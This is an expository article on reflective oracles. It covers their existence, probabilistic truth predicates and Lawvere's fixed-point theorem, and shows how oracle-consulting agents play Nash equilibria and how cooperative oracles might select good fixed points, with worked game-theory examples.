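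Wyeth and colleagues identify a case where the old answers stay correct. Suppose a set of machines send queries only about one another, and O already answers correctly about all of them. Let R contain the queries about every other machine. Repairing the answers to the queries in R does not affect any machine in the original set, so O′ is reflective on all queries. One can therefore settle the answers for a self-contained group of machines first, in any consistent way, and then fill in the rest. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a linearly independent set of vectors to a basis.

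### The probabilistic truth predicate

A similar fixed-point argument appeared two years earlier in logic. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a paper by Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. That paper concerns a theorem Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s, which states that a formal language that can express enough arithmetic cannot contain its own truth predicate, a formula that correctly picks out the language's true sentences. With such a predicate, one could write a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true.

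One standard response is a hierarchy of languages, where each language can discuss truth only in the languages below it, much like the hierarchy of halting oracles. Another is to leave some sentences neither true nor false. In the excerpt that MIRI published, the four authors object that the second approach has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that it makes many ordinary statements about self-reference undefined along with the paradoxes. They give the language a symbol for probability instead.

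Let P(φ) be the probability that the system assigns to a sentence φ, and let P('φ') be the expression in the language that is meant to stand for that number. The probabilities must be coherent. For example, tautologies must get probability 1, and P(φ) must equal P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). Ideally, P('φ') would also match P(φ) exactly, meaning that for any rational numbers a and b, P(φ) would lie between a and b if and only if the sentence "a < P('φ') < b" had probability 1.

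*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows that this is impossible, using a sentence G equivalent to "P('G') < 1". If P(G) is less than 1, then "P('G') < 1" must have probability 1. But that sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, then "P('G') < 1" has probability 1, so P(G) must be less than 1.

The 2013 paper therefore keeps only one direction. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the system must assign probability 1 to the sentence "a < P('φ') < b", but the converse need not hold. Suppose a sentence H is equivalent to "P('H') < 0.3". The rule would force P(H) to be 1 if it were below 0.3, and 0 if it were above 0.3, so P(H) must be exactly 0.3. The system then assigns probability 1 to P('H') being within any given positive distance of 0.3, but only probability 0.3 to P('H') being below 0.3. Like a reflective oracle, it avoids the paradox because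 the rule doesn't fix its answer when the probability exactly equals the threshold.

The existence proof again uses Kakutani's theorem. The space consists of all coherent probability assignments that give probability 1 to the axioms of some base theory. The map sends each assignment Q to the set of assignments that are certain of every true statement of the form "Q(φ) is strictly between a and b". A fixed point is an assignment that is certain of every true statement of this form about itself. The strict inequalities help give the map a closed graph, because if Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does any number close enough to Q(φ).

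This approach has limits that reflective oracles do not share in the same form. *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, a later forum post, proves that such assignments give all their probability to non-standard models, which contain "whole numbers" larger than every ordinary one. The sentence G suggests why. P(G) is 1, so the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('G') is less than 1. For every ordinary n, it also assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('G') is greater than 1 − 1/n. Only a non-standard model contains a number that meets all these conditions.

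According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, no coherent assignment that satisfies the one-directional principle can give positive probability to its own coherence together with an internal statement of the principle. The result came from an attempt to build a probabilistic logic that could reason about reflective oracles, and thereby about itself.

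### Diagonalization and fixed points

The proof shows that diagonal arguments don't rule out reflective oracles, and a theorem F. William Lawvere published in 1969 helps explain why. Suppose a numbered list contains every function of a certain kind from the natural numbers to a set Y, and let f(i) be the function at position i. Let h be any function of a suitable kind from Y to itself, and define g(n) = h(f(n)(n)), which applies h to each diagonal entry of the list. If g is on the list at position i, then g(i) = h(f(i)(i)) = h(g(i)), so g(i) is a fixed point of h.

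If Y contains only 0 and 1, the function that swaps them has no fixed point, so no complete list can exist. Expanding Y to the whole interval from 0 to 1 removes this contradiction, because the swap 1 − y has the fixed point ½. The list guarantees a fixed point only if it contains every function exactly. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* gives the example of functions from the natural numbers to a circle. A numbered list can come arbitrarily close to every such function, yet rotating the circle can leave no point fixed.

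Every continuous function from the interval to itself has a fixed point, but this does not guarantee that a complete list exists. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant asked a topological version of this question, which is whether some space X has a continuous map onto all the continuous functions from X to the interval.

SamEisenstat (2017) answered the corresponding question for computation in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*. Given a reflective oracle, we can number all the programs that can query it. Some never halt on certain inputs, so we replace each program with a version that always halts, using coin flips and binary search as in the previous section. Let f(i)(n) be the probability that the repaired program i outputs 1 on input n. A program with access to the oracle can sample from every function on this list, and the list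 includes every function that such a program can represent as the probability that its 0-or-1 output is 1. Ordinary computation has no such list, because no program can list exactly the programs that always halt. With the oracle, the diagonal function 1 − f(n)(n) is on the list at some position i, so f(i)(i) = 1 − f(i)(i), which gives f(i)(i) = ½.

SamEisenstat also used the list to derive Brouwer's theorem. The derivation is circular, as the post acknowledges, because the oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's. It still shows that the oracle's existence and Brouwer's theorem are close to equivalent. Garrabrant's topological question is separate, and *Scott Garrabrant’s problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere* announced a preprint arguing that no such space X exists.

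### What the proof leaves undetermined

Fan's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be many. Suppose a machine M queries the oracle about itself at threshold ½ and outputs the answer. If x is the probability that the answer is 1, then eval(M) = x, and the rules accept x = 0, x = ½ and x = 1. The stronger theorem explains why any distribution can be used to complete a machine that loops forever. Wyeth and colleagues fix that completion first, and the theorem guarantees that consistent remaining answers exist.

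The proof also gives no procedure for finding a fixed point. Repeating the update does not work even for the contrary machine. If we start with x = 0 and eval(M) = 1, the query rule changes x to 1, and then the eval rule changes eval(M) to 0. The next update returns x to 0, and the one after that returns eval(M) to 1, so the tables cycle through the same four states forever and never reach ½.

Leike and colleagues call the proof non-constructive and note that it uses the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices to be made without a rule for making them. For finite sets of queries with a limit on the number of calls, Fallenstein and colleagues found a more elementary proof using games, which provides a method for finding the oracle. Leike and colleagues later constructed a reflective oracle for the infinite case that a program can approximate.

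## Why agents that consult the oracle play Nash equilibria

Fallenstein and colleagues designed an agent that chooses its action with a single query to a reflective oracle. When several such agents share a world and an oracle, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, although none of them is explicitly programmed to play one.

### An agent that makes one query

The agent starts with a world program W, a probabilistic oracle machine that simulates the agent's surroundings and returns a description of what happens. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, W picks a hypothesis at random, using the agent's probabilities, and simulates that world. The agent's program A is part of W. In Fallenstein and colleagues' example, the agent receives $20 if A outputs 0 and $15 if A outputs 1.

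To compare its actions, the agent also needs W(a), a counterfactual version of the world program that simulates the same world with the agent's action replaced by a. For a computer controlling a robot, W(1) would simulate the robot's surroundings with the computer's output signal overwritten by 1. Comparing actions this way follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause, not by what it would be evidence for.

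Finally, the agent has a utility function u, a table that assigns each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1. The agent should choose the action with the higher expected utility, and may choose either if they tie.

An agent could try to estimate the expected utilities of its two actions by running W(0) and W(1) many times, but if the world contains another agent doing the same, neither ever finishes. Binary search with the oracle avoids that loop, but as Wyeth and colleagues point out, it does not handle ties, so an agent that waited to find a difference between the two utilities might never act. Ties are common in games. At the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, for example, each player's two actions have equal expected utility.

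The agent therefore uses a machine E, which runs W(1) once and W(0) once, then outputs 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2

and otherwise outputs 0. The difference between the two utilities lies between −1 and 1, so the formula always gives a valid probability. The agent's entire program is

A = O(E, ½).

It queries whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than ½ and takes the action with the same number as the answer.

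Let U(0) and U(1) be the expected utilities of the two actions. Averaged over the possible outcomes of the two runs, E outputs 1 with probability (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2. This is above ½ if action 1 is better, below ½ if action 0 is better, and exactly ½ if they tie. A reflective oracle must answer 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and may answer at random in the third, so the agent always takes a best action. Conversely, if the agent always takes a best action, the oracle's answer to this query meets the reflective conditions.

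In the example with $20 and $15, we can divide the amounts by 20 to get utilities of 1 and 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

In an uncertain world, a single run of E can easily favor the worse action, since E draws only one sample of each outcome. This does no harm because the agent never runs E. It queries the oracle, whose answer depends on E's overall probability, averaged over all possible runs. Querying the oracle instead of running E also prevents endless loops. E may simulate a world full of similar agents, but each of them makes one query and halts.

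An agent with more than two actions can compare action 0 with action 1, then compare the winner with action 2, and so on, using a separate machine like E for each pair. With k actions, it makes k − 1 queries. It can also randomize among several tied actions this way. At the equilibrium of Rock, Paper, Scissors, all three actions tie. If the agent picks rock or paper with probability ½ each after the first query, then switches to scissors with probability ⅓ after the second, it plays each action a third of the time.

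### Several agents in one world

The same construction applies to a world with n agents, each with two actions. Let F be the program that takes their actions and returns the outcome. For agent i, the counterfactual world Wᵢ(a) fixes that agent's action at a and runs the other agents' programs as usual. Each agent has its own utility function uᵢ and machine Eᵢ, and its program is Aᵢ = O(Eᵢ, ½).

The code is circular because E₁ contains player 2's program, which refers to E₂, which contains player 1's program. Such programs exist by Kleene's recursion theorem.

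Let sᵢ be the probability that player i plays 1, which is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 to player i's query. These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player, sᵢ is 1 when action 1 has the higher expected utility against the others' strategies and 0 when action 0 does. If the two actions tie, sᵢ can be any probability.

The reflective conditions require the same of the oracle's answer about Eᵢ, because Eᵢ's probability of outputting 1 is above, below or equal to ½ in exactly these three cases. The players' strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the players' queries.

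### A worked example

In the following game, each cell gives player 1's utility and then player 2's. Player 1 wants the actions to match, preferably with both playing action 1, and player 2 wants them to differ.

| | Player 2 plays 0 | Player 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays 0 | ½, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 plays 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 expects s₂ from playing 1 and (1 − s₂)/2 from playing 0. Player 2 expects 1 − s₁ from playing 1 and s₁ from playing 0. Putting these into the formula for E gives

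P(E₁ = 1) = (3s₂ + 1)/4 and P(E₂ = 1) = 1 − s₁.

If s₂ were above ⅓, E₁'s probability would be above ½ and player 1 would always play 1. Then E₂'s probability would be 0 and player 2 would always play 0, which contradicts s₂ being above ⅓. If s₂ were below ⅓, player 1 would always play 0 and player 2 would always play 1, which is also a contradiction. So s₂ is ⅓. Player 2 therefore randomizes, which is possible only if E₂'s probability is ½, so s₁ is ½. Every reflective oracle must answer 1 with probability ½ to player 1's query and ⅓ to player 2's.

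We can check the result for player 1 by listing the possible outcomes of running E₁. E₁ simulates player 2 twice, once in W₁(1) and once in W₁(0), and the two oracle calls are independent.

| Player 2's action in W₁(1) | Player 2's action in W₁(0) | Chance of this case | Utilities from playing 1 and 0 | Chance that E₁ outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2/9 | 1 and ½ | ¾ |
| 1 | 1 | 1/9 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
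| 0 | 0 | 4/9 | 0 and ½ | ¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 2/9 | 0 and 0 | ½ |

Weighting the last column by the chance of each case gives 1/6 + 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = ½, so player 1's actions do tie.

The value s₂ = ⅓ makes player 1 indifferent. It doesn't appear in player 2's program or depend on player 2's utilities. If we raised player 1's reward for matching on 0 from ½ to 1, player 2 would have to play 1 half the time, while player 1's own strategy would stay the same, which is a familiar oddity of mixed equilibria.

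### Every equilibrium comes from some oracle

For any equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. We start with an oracle that answers 1 to each player's query with that player's equilibrium probability. By the result above, this oracle is reflective on the players' queries. Since F only looks up payoffs in a table, the players' machines query the oracle only about one another. By the stronger existence theorem, we can therefore keep the answers to these queries and choose the rest so that the whole oracle is reflective. The payoffs must be rational because the machines can only flip coins whose bias is rational.

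When a game has several equilibria, different reflective oracles can lead to different ones. Many oracles also lead to the same equilibrium, because they give the same answers to the players' queries and differ only on other queries. jessicata described the relationship between reflective oracles and equilibria as one-to-one, which is accurate if we consider only the answers to the players' queries.

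Wyeth and colleagues extended the construction to games with many rounds, in which each player wants to maximize its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Because distant rewards count for little, a player can estimate each action's value to any accuracy by looking far enough ahead. It then chooses between two actions with one query at ½, as before.

The resulting equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that each player's strategy is optimal even after sequences of moves that never occur in play. This rules out empty threats, where a player gains by threatening a punishment it would not want to carry out.

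### Turning queries into a game

The construction also works in reverse. Fallenstein and colleagues start with a finite list of queries and build a game whose equilibria give reflective answers to them. The machines in these queries may call the oracle only on queries from the list, and each machine may make at most B calls. If the list has n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players with two actions each.

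Each query has one main player, whose probability of playing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering 1. For a query about machine M with threshold p, playing 0 always gives a payoff of p, while playing 1 gives an expected payoff of P(M = 1). The main player therefore prefers 1 if P(M = 1) is above p and 0 if it is below, as the reflective conditions require.

The probability that M outputs 1 depends on the answers M receives, so the game needs players to supply those answers. The main players cannot supply them, because the answers M receives have to stay fixed when a main player considers switching actions. Suppose the main player for the contrary machine did supply the machine's answer. If it played 1, the machine would receive 1 and output 0, so the player would get nothing. Playing 0 would give it a payoff of ½, so it would always play 0. But if the oracle always answers 0,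 the contrary machine always outputs 1, and the answer is wrong. M may also repeat a query, in which case it needs several independent answers.

Each main player therefore has B copy players, whose actions serve as the oracle's answers. Each copy must play 1 with the same probability as its main player, so the game pairs it with an auxiliary player. The copy receives a payoff of 1 if it matches the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player receives a payoff of 1 if it matches the main player and differs from the copy.

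Suppose the main player plays 1 with probability s and the copy with probability c. The auxiliary player expects (1 − s)c from playing 0 and s(1 − c) from playing 1, a difference of c − s. If c were greater than s, the auxiliary player would always play 0. The copy would then do best by always playing 0 too, so c would be 0, which contradicts c > s. If c were less than s, both would always play 1, so c would be 1, which contradicts c < s. So c equals s in every equilibrium.

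For the contrary machine, n and B are both 1, which gives three players. The table lists every combination of actions and the payoffs.

| Main | Copy | Auxiliary | Main's payoff | Copy's payoff | Auxiliary's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
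| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The main player expects 1 − c from playing 1 and ½ from playing 0. If c were below ½, the main player would always play 1, so s would be 1. But c must equal s, so c would also be 1, which is a contradiction. If c were above ½, the same reasoning would make c equal 0, another contradiction. So s and c are both ½. The copy randomizes only if its two actions have equal expected payoffs, which requires the auxiliary player to play each action half the time. All three players therefore play each action with probability ½, and the main player's action gives the oracle's answer.

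The game for the machine from earlier that queries the oracle about itself twice, and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0, needs five players. The expected payoff of playing 1 must now be (1 − s)², so the main player is indifferent only when s = 1 − 1/√2. All the payoffs in this game can be rational, but the equilibrium probability is irrational. An oracle restricted to rational answer probabilities therefore could not always answer correctly.

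Converting a game into queries and back makes it larger. In the two-player example, each player's machine simulates the other player twice, so n and B are both 2. The reverse construction then gives ten players. The two main players still play 1 with probabilities ½ and ⅓.

### Whether players are still special

Fallenstein and colleagues present their result as a foundation for classical game theory because it doesn't require a theorist to list the players. Player 1's program doesn't define what a player is, so it would work just as well if a biased coin replaced player 2. If the coin came up 1 with probability 0.4, E₁'s probability would be 0.55 and player 1 would always play 1.

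If player 2 is a coin that comes up 1 exactly a third of the time, player 1's actions tie, and the oracle may answer player 1's query with any probability. If player 2 is an agent, that probability must be ½, because otherwise player 2 would change its play in response. Player 1's program takes the same form in both cases, but the oracle's consistent answers differ.

This fits the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1996 argument that games need no special concept of rationality, because the acts of other agents are facts about an uncertain world, like natural disasters (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015). With the oracle, this view is consistent even when all the agents can predict one another.

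The agent's own place in the world remains special, however, because to build W(a), someone must identify which part of the world is the agent's output and specify what would happen if that part were different. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent has this counterfactual model. A description of the physical world in terms of particles or cells would not show which part is the agent's output.

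### What the result assumes

Causal decision theory matters most when the players resemble each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets ⅔ if both cooperate and ⅓ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Let action 1 be defection. Defecting pays ⅓ more than cooperating against any strategy, so each player's E outputs 1 with probability ⅔. The oracle therefore always answers 1, and both players defect.

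The players defect even if they reason in exactly the same way and know it. Each could then treat its own cooperation as strong evidence that the other will cooperate, but Wᵢ(a) changes only one player's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defends defection here on the grounds that cooperating would be a sign of a good outcome but would not cause one. Critics of causal decision theory reply that in Newcomb's problem, which is closely related, people who act on such signs end up richer. Agents that treat their own choice as evidence need a different construction and may not play Nash equilibria.

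The result also depends on the oracle's answers being independent. Suppose the oracle used a single coin flip to answer both players in Matching Pennies. Each answer would still be 1 half the time, and each player's two actions would still have equal expected payoffs, so the answers would meet both reflective conditions. But the pennies would match every time, and the first player would always win. The second player could do better by ignoring the oracle and always playing heads, so this is not an equilibrium.

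Robert Aumann studied rational players who base their choices on private random signals. He found that they end up in a Nash equilibrium if the signals are independent, and in a correlated equilibrium if the signals may be correlated. Correlated equilibrium is a broader concept, and the correlation can be useful, as when two drivers coordinate by obeying a traffic light. The independence built into the oracle's definition therefore helps determine which kind of equilibrium the agents play.

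Finally, all the players must consult the same oracle. Suppose Ann and Bob each get 2 if both play 0, 1 if both play 1, and nothing if their actions differ. One reflective oracle may lead both to play 0, and another may lead both to play 1. If Ann uses the second and Bob uses the first, Ann plays 1, Bob plays 0, and both get nothing. Each oracle is correct about machines that use it, but Ann's oracle is wrong about Bob, who uses the other one. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that equilibria arise naturally to the extent that it is "natural to supply players with a common reflective oracle."

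The players also need to agree about the game, because the proof uses a single program F for everyone. If each player had a different mistaken model of F, each would maximize expected utility in its own model, and the result might not be an equilibrium of the game they were playing.

### Self-ratification

Fallenstein and colleagues compare their result with James Joyce and Allan Gibbard's earlier justification of mixed equilibria, which is also based on causal decision theory. Joyce and Gibbard use the idea of a self-ratifying action, one that still looks best once the agent takes into account the evidence that it has chosen that action.

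Some decisions have no self-ratifying action. In a well-known example, a man knows that he has an appointment with Death at midnight and will survive only if they are in different cities. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, but Death is good at predicting where he will be. Whichever city he chooses, his choice is evidence that Death will be there, so he would rather be in the other one. Flipping a coin is self-ratifying if Death cannot predict how it lands.

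We can write this story as a world program. The man's program is O(E, ½), where 1 means Aleppo. Death sends the oracle the same query and goes to the city its answer indicates. Let x be the probability of the answer 1. The man survives with probability 1 − x if he goes to Aleppo and x if he stays, so E outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. This is the same equation as for the contrary machine, so the oracle must answer 1 half the time. Because Death makes a separate call, the man survives half the time. If he learned which city he had picked, he would still know nothing more about where Death is going, so he would have no reason to change his mind.

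In this case the oracle and self-ratification give the same answer, but in different ways. To check whether an action is self-ratifying, an agent has to update its beliefs on taking that action, which the oracle-based agent never does. The consistency comes instead from the reflective conditions, which apply to every machine at once and which Fallenstein and colleagues call "similar to self-ratification." The existence theorem also guarantees that a consistent answer exists, whereas an agent that cannot randomize may have no self-ratifying option.

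### How players come to have correct beliefs

Epistemic game theory studies what players would have to know or believe to play an equilibrium. If two players with definite strategies each correctly believe what the other will do and choose a best response, their choices form a Nash equilibrium by definition.

Aumann and Adam Brandenburger published a theorem for mixed strategies in 1995. It shows that the players' predictions about one another form a Nash equilibrium if those predictions are common knowledge, the players start from a common prior in which their choices are independent, and every player is rational and certain that the others are rational.

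The oracle satisfies several of these conditions. Its calls are independent, and because all the players share it, they have the same correct predictions about one another. They need not believe the others are rational, since each player's machine runs whatever programs the world contains. If player 2 were a program that always played 0, player 1 would respond to that.

The two approaches also interpret the probabilities differently. In Aumann and Brandenburger's version, nobody randomizes, and a mixed strategy describes the other players' uncertainty about what a player will do. Player 2 in the worked example might play 0 every time for private reasons, as long as player 1 still assigned that move a probability of ⅔. With an oracle, player 2 randomizes, playing 0 with probability ⅔, and player 1's machine uses that same probability.

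Critics of Nash equilibrium ask how players who choose simultaneously could form correct beliefs about one another. Tan and Werlang were among the first to raise this objection, in 1988, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it has since become more common. One reply is that shared history or culture may give people the right expectations, especially in coordination games.

Reflective oracles do not resolve this objection, because the players' beliefs are correct by assumption. However, they show that perfect predictors can take part in the game they are predicting, which Binmore doubted. Players that consult the oracle perfectly predict the probabilities of one another's actions and still act, so the beliefs that game theory assumes are at least consistent.

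The objection is especially hard to answer for mixed strategies. Player 2 in the worked example is indifferent between its actions, so it has no incentive to play 1 exactly a third of the time. In the oracle model, it does so because any other probability would make some of the oracle's answers wrong. Real players have no oracle, so something else would have to bring them to that probability and keep them there.

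## Many consistent oracles, and the problem of choosing one

Suppose a newspaper asks a reflective oracle whether a bank will fail with probability greater than 60%, and prints the answer. If the answer is yes, worried customers withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. If the answer is no, they leave their money where it is and the bank fails with probability 0.1. We can treat the newspaper, the customers and the bank as one machine B, which queries the oracle about itself at threshold 0.6 and outputs 1 if the bank fails. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then

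P(B = 1) = 0.1(1 − x) + 0.95x = 0.1 + 0.85x.

Three values of x meet the reflective conditions.

| Probability of the answer 1 | Probability that the bank fails | Why the answer is consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Failure is below the threshold, so the oracle must answer 0 |
| 10/17, about 0.59 | 0.6 | Failure is exactly at the threshold, so the oracle may randomize |
| 1 | 0.95 | Failure is above the threshold, so the oracle must answer 1 |

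All three kinds of oracle are perfectly accurate. The customers would presumably prefer the one under which the bank probably survives, but the definition doesn't single it out, or indicate which of the three training a real predictor would produce. Averaging oracles doesn't solve the problem either. Halfway between the first and last oracles, x is ½ and the bank fails with probability 0.525, which is below the threshold, so an oracle that sometimes answers 1 is wrong.

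Ten unrelated banks of this kind have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, consistent combinations of failure probabilities. In games, the choice of oracle determines which Nash equilibrium the players reach, since every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) studies oracles that answer with a set of values and so do not have to choose one. The proposals below are instead attempts to find a good way to choose a single answer.

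### An oracle for any probability distribution

Machines that never halt allow a much wider choice of consistent oracles than the bank does. Wyeth and colleagues show that for every probability measure on sequences of symbols, some reflective oracle makes that measure computable. Here, a measure gives each finite string a probability equal to the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions. Ordinary programs cannot compute most measures.

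The argument relies on the fact that an oracle can complete a looping machine in any way. Let T be a machine that loops forever on every input and never queries the oracle, and let μ be any measure. For each input string, we can set T's cutoffs to μ's probabilities for the next symbol, then use the stronger existence theorem to fill in the oracle's other answers. A program with access to this oracle can then find μ's probabilities to any accuracy by binary search, using queries about T.

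For example, if we number all the ordinary programs, μ could give probability 1 to the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. No ordinary program can compute this sequence, but with the right oracle, a program can compute it one bit at a time by querying T at threshold ½ on the bits found so far. This is compatible with the theorem that no single procedure decides halting with every reflective oracle, because this method works only with oracles whose answers about T contain the sequence.

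Wyeth and colleagues note that no single oracle makes every measure computable, so we must pick the measure before the oracle. There are uncountably many measures but only countably many machines, so any one oracle makes only countably many measures computable.

Reflective oracles also have a good deal in common. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if an ordinary program can estimate a measure to any chosen accuracy, then some single machine has that measure as its completion under every reflective oracle. An agent can therefore use any reflective oracle to predict dice or the weather, given a computable model of either. The choice of oracle matters for predictions about machines that loop, depend on ties, or react to predictions about themselves, as the bank does.

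### Players that rule out bad outcomes

The most studied case of choosing well is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 cooperate, with payoffs

U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q.

Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. The oracle-based agents of the previous section always defect in this game with every reflective oracle, so choosing a different oracle cannot help them. To cooperate, they would have to choose their actions in another way.

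One proposal rewrites the players so that bad outcomes become inconsistent. It aims for what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, where players who reason alike take this into account and cooperate. Each player uses binary search to find its own strategy and the other player's, up to a small error δ. It then checks whether both players would gain from shifting slightly toward some pair of actions. If so, it plays its half of that pair with probability ε and the strategy it found for itself with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small but much larger than δ. Otherwise it plays the strategy it found for itself.

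Suppose δ is 0.0001, ε is 0.01, and the oracle's answers put both players' chances of cooperating at ½. Both would gain if both cooperated a little more, so each player cooperates with probability 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.505. But that contradicts the oracle's answers, which put the probability within 0.0001 of ½. The same contradiction arises wherever a small joint change would help both players. In this game, the consistent outcomes that remain are approximately Pareto optimal, meaning that no change makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

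This is too generous. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, an outcome is Pareto optimal only if at least one player always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, the new player must therefore cooperate nearly all the time and loses about 1. A patched version defects whenever its expected payoff is clearly below 0, the payoff from mutual defection. When two patched players meet, one cooperates nearly always and the other at least about half the time.

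If both players try to do better by defecting whenever their payoff is below ½, mutual defection becomes consistent again, because each player gets 0 and therefore defects. To avoid this, the set of acceptable outcomes has to include mutual defection, so that the players can improve on it, and exclude outcomes that favor the opponent too much. Players with moderate demands can still cooperate, but if both are too greedy, no good outcome is acceptable to both and they defect. Demanding more gives a player a higher payoff against some opponents and a lower one against others.

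The method can also get stuck, because it looks only for small improvements. In the Stag Hunt, a player who hunts hare always gets 3, and a player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. If both hunt stag with probability s, each expects 4s² + 3(1 − s), which increases with s only when s is above ⅜. If both start by hunting hare, a small step toward stag lowers both expected payoffs, so they stay at 3 each when they could have had 4. The case for all of these players relies on informal fixed-point arguments, not full proofs.

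### Choosing among the fixed points

In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposed choosing a good fixed point for the players instead of having them rule out bad ones. The work was joint with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Every machine has a utility function, which might be written as a comment in its code. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that is, roughly, Pareto optimal for the machines involved in each computation.

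Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with the same probability as the other. Every shared probability from 0 (mutual defection) to 1 (mutual cooperation) is then a fixed point, and a cooperative oracle selects mutual cooperation. It must still be as accurate as any other reflective oracle, and it cannot change the programs themselves. If player 1 still matches player 2, but player 2's probability of cooperating is always one percentage point below player 1's, with a minimum of zero, then mutual defection is the only fixed point and the cooperative oracle must select it.

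The second post of *Cooperative Oracles* turns this into a bargaining procedure. Each player has a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, though it may be exploiting others. The set must come from a response rule that has a closed graph and gives the player a non-empty, convex set of acceptable strategies for anything the players might do. An outcome is in the fair set if the player's own strategy is among the acceptable ones. These are the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, so at least one outcome is fair to everyone. The procedure picks a Pareto optimum among these outcomes. One always exists because the set of them is compact, so we can keep only the outcomes that are best for player 1, then the best of those for player 2, and so on. The post gives full proofs.

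Each of the two matching players considers itself exploited if the other gets more, so player 1 accepts p ≤ q and player 2 accepts q ≤ p. Only outcomes with p = q are fair to both, and the best of these for both players is mutual cooperation.

Now suppose that each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. It would then get 1.1 and the other would get 0.8. For every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other's fall at least 0.1 below 0.8. Player 1 therefore accepts an outcome only if

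U₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − U₁) = 0.69 + 0.1U₁,

and player 2's condition is the same with the players exchanged. The two limits meet where both payoffs equal 0.69/0.9, or about 0.77, and no outcome that is fair to both gives either player more. Each cooperates about 77% of the time. Their incompatible ideas of fairness cost them something, but don't lead to mutual defection.

The procedure doesn't always settle on one outcome. If player 2 always cooperates and player 1 accepts anything with p ≤ q, then q is 1 and p can be any probability. Increasing p helps player 2 and hurts player 1, so every value is Pareto optimal, and the choice among them is arbitrary. The players also need their own ideas of fairness, and Garrabrant described where those should come from as a wide-open problem.

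### Spectators

Ordinary Pareto optimality can't be used to choose among reflective oracles, because each oracle serves every machine at once. For every machine with a utility function, there is another machine with the negative of that function. Any change of oracle that helps the first hurts the second, so no change is a Pareto improvement and every reflective oracle is Pareto optimal.

The third post of *Cooperative Oracles* shows the problem with a single spectator. Add a player 3 to the Prisoner's Dilemma who has no actions but wants the other two to do badly, with

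U₃ = −U₁ − U₂ = −p − q.

If players 1 and 2 match, with p = q = t, the three payoffs are t, t and −2t. Increasing t helps players 1 and 2 and hurts player 3, so every t from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal. Player 3 can do nothing in the game, but its preferences make mutual defection Pareto optimal.

A stratified Pareto optimum takes account of who depends on whom. A player depends on another if its utility or its idea of fairness refers to what the other does, and it also depends on whatever that other player depends on. For machines, Garrabrant counts a query to the oracle about another machine as dependence on it. Every player counts as depending on itself. A change is a stratified improvement for a player if

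- that player's utility increases,
- nobody that the player depends on becomes worse off, and
- only players who depend on that player change their strategies.

An outcome is stratified Pareto optimal if no player has such an improvement available among the outcomes that are fair to everyone.

In the example, players 1 and 2 depend on each other, and player 3 depends on both, but neither depends on player 3. If t is below 1, raising it to 1 is a stratified improvement for player 1, because player 2 gains as well and player 3's loss doesn't count. Once t is 1, player 3 would like to lower it, but that would hurt players 1 and 2, on whom player 3 depends. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only stratified optimum.

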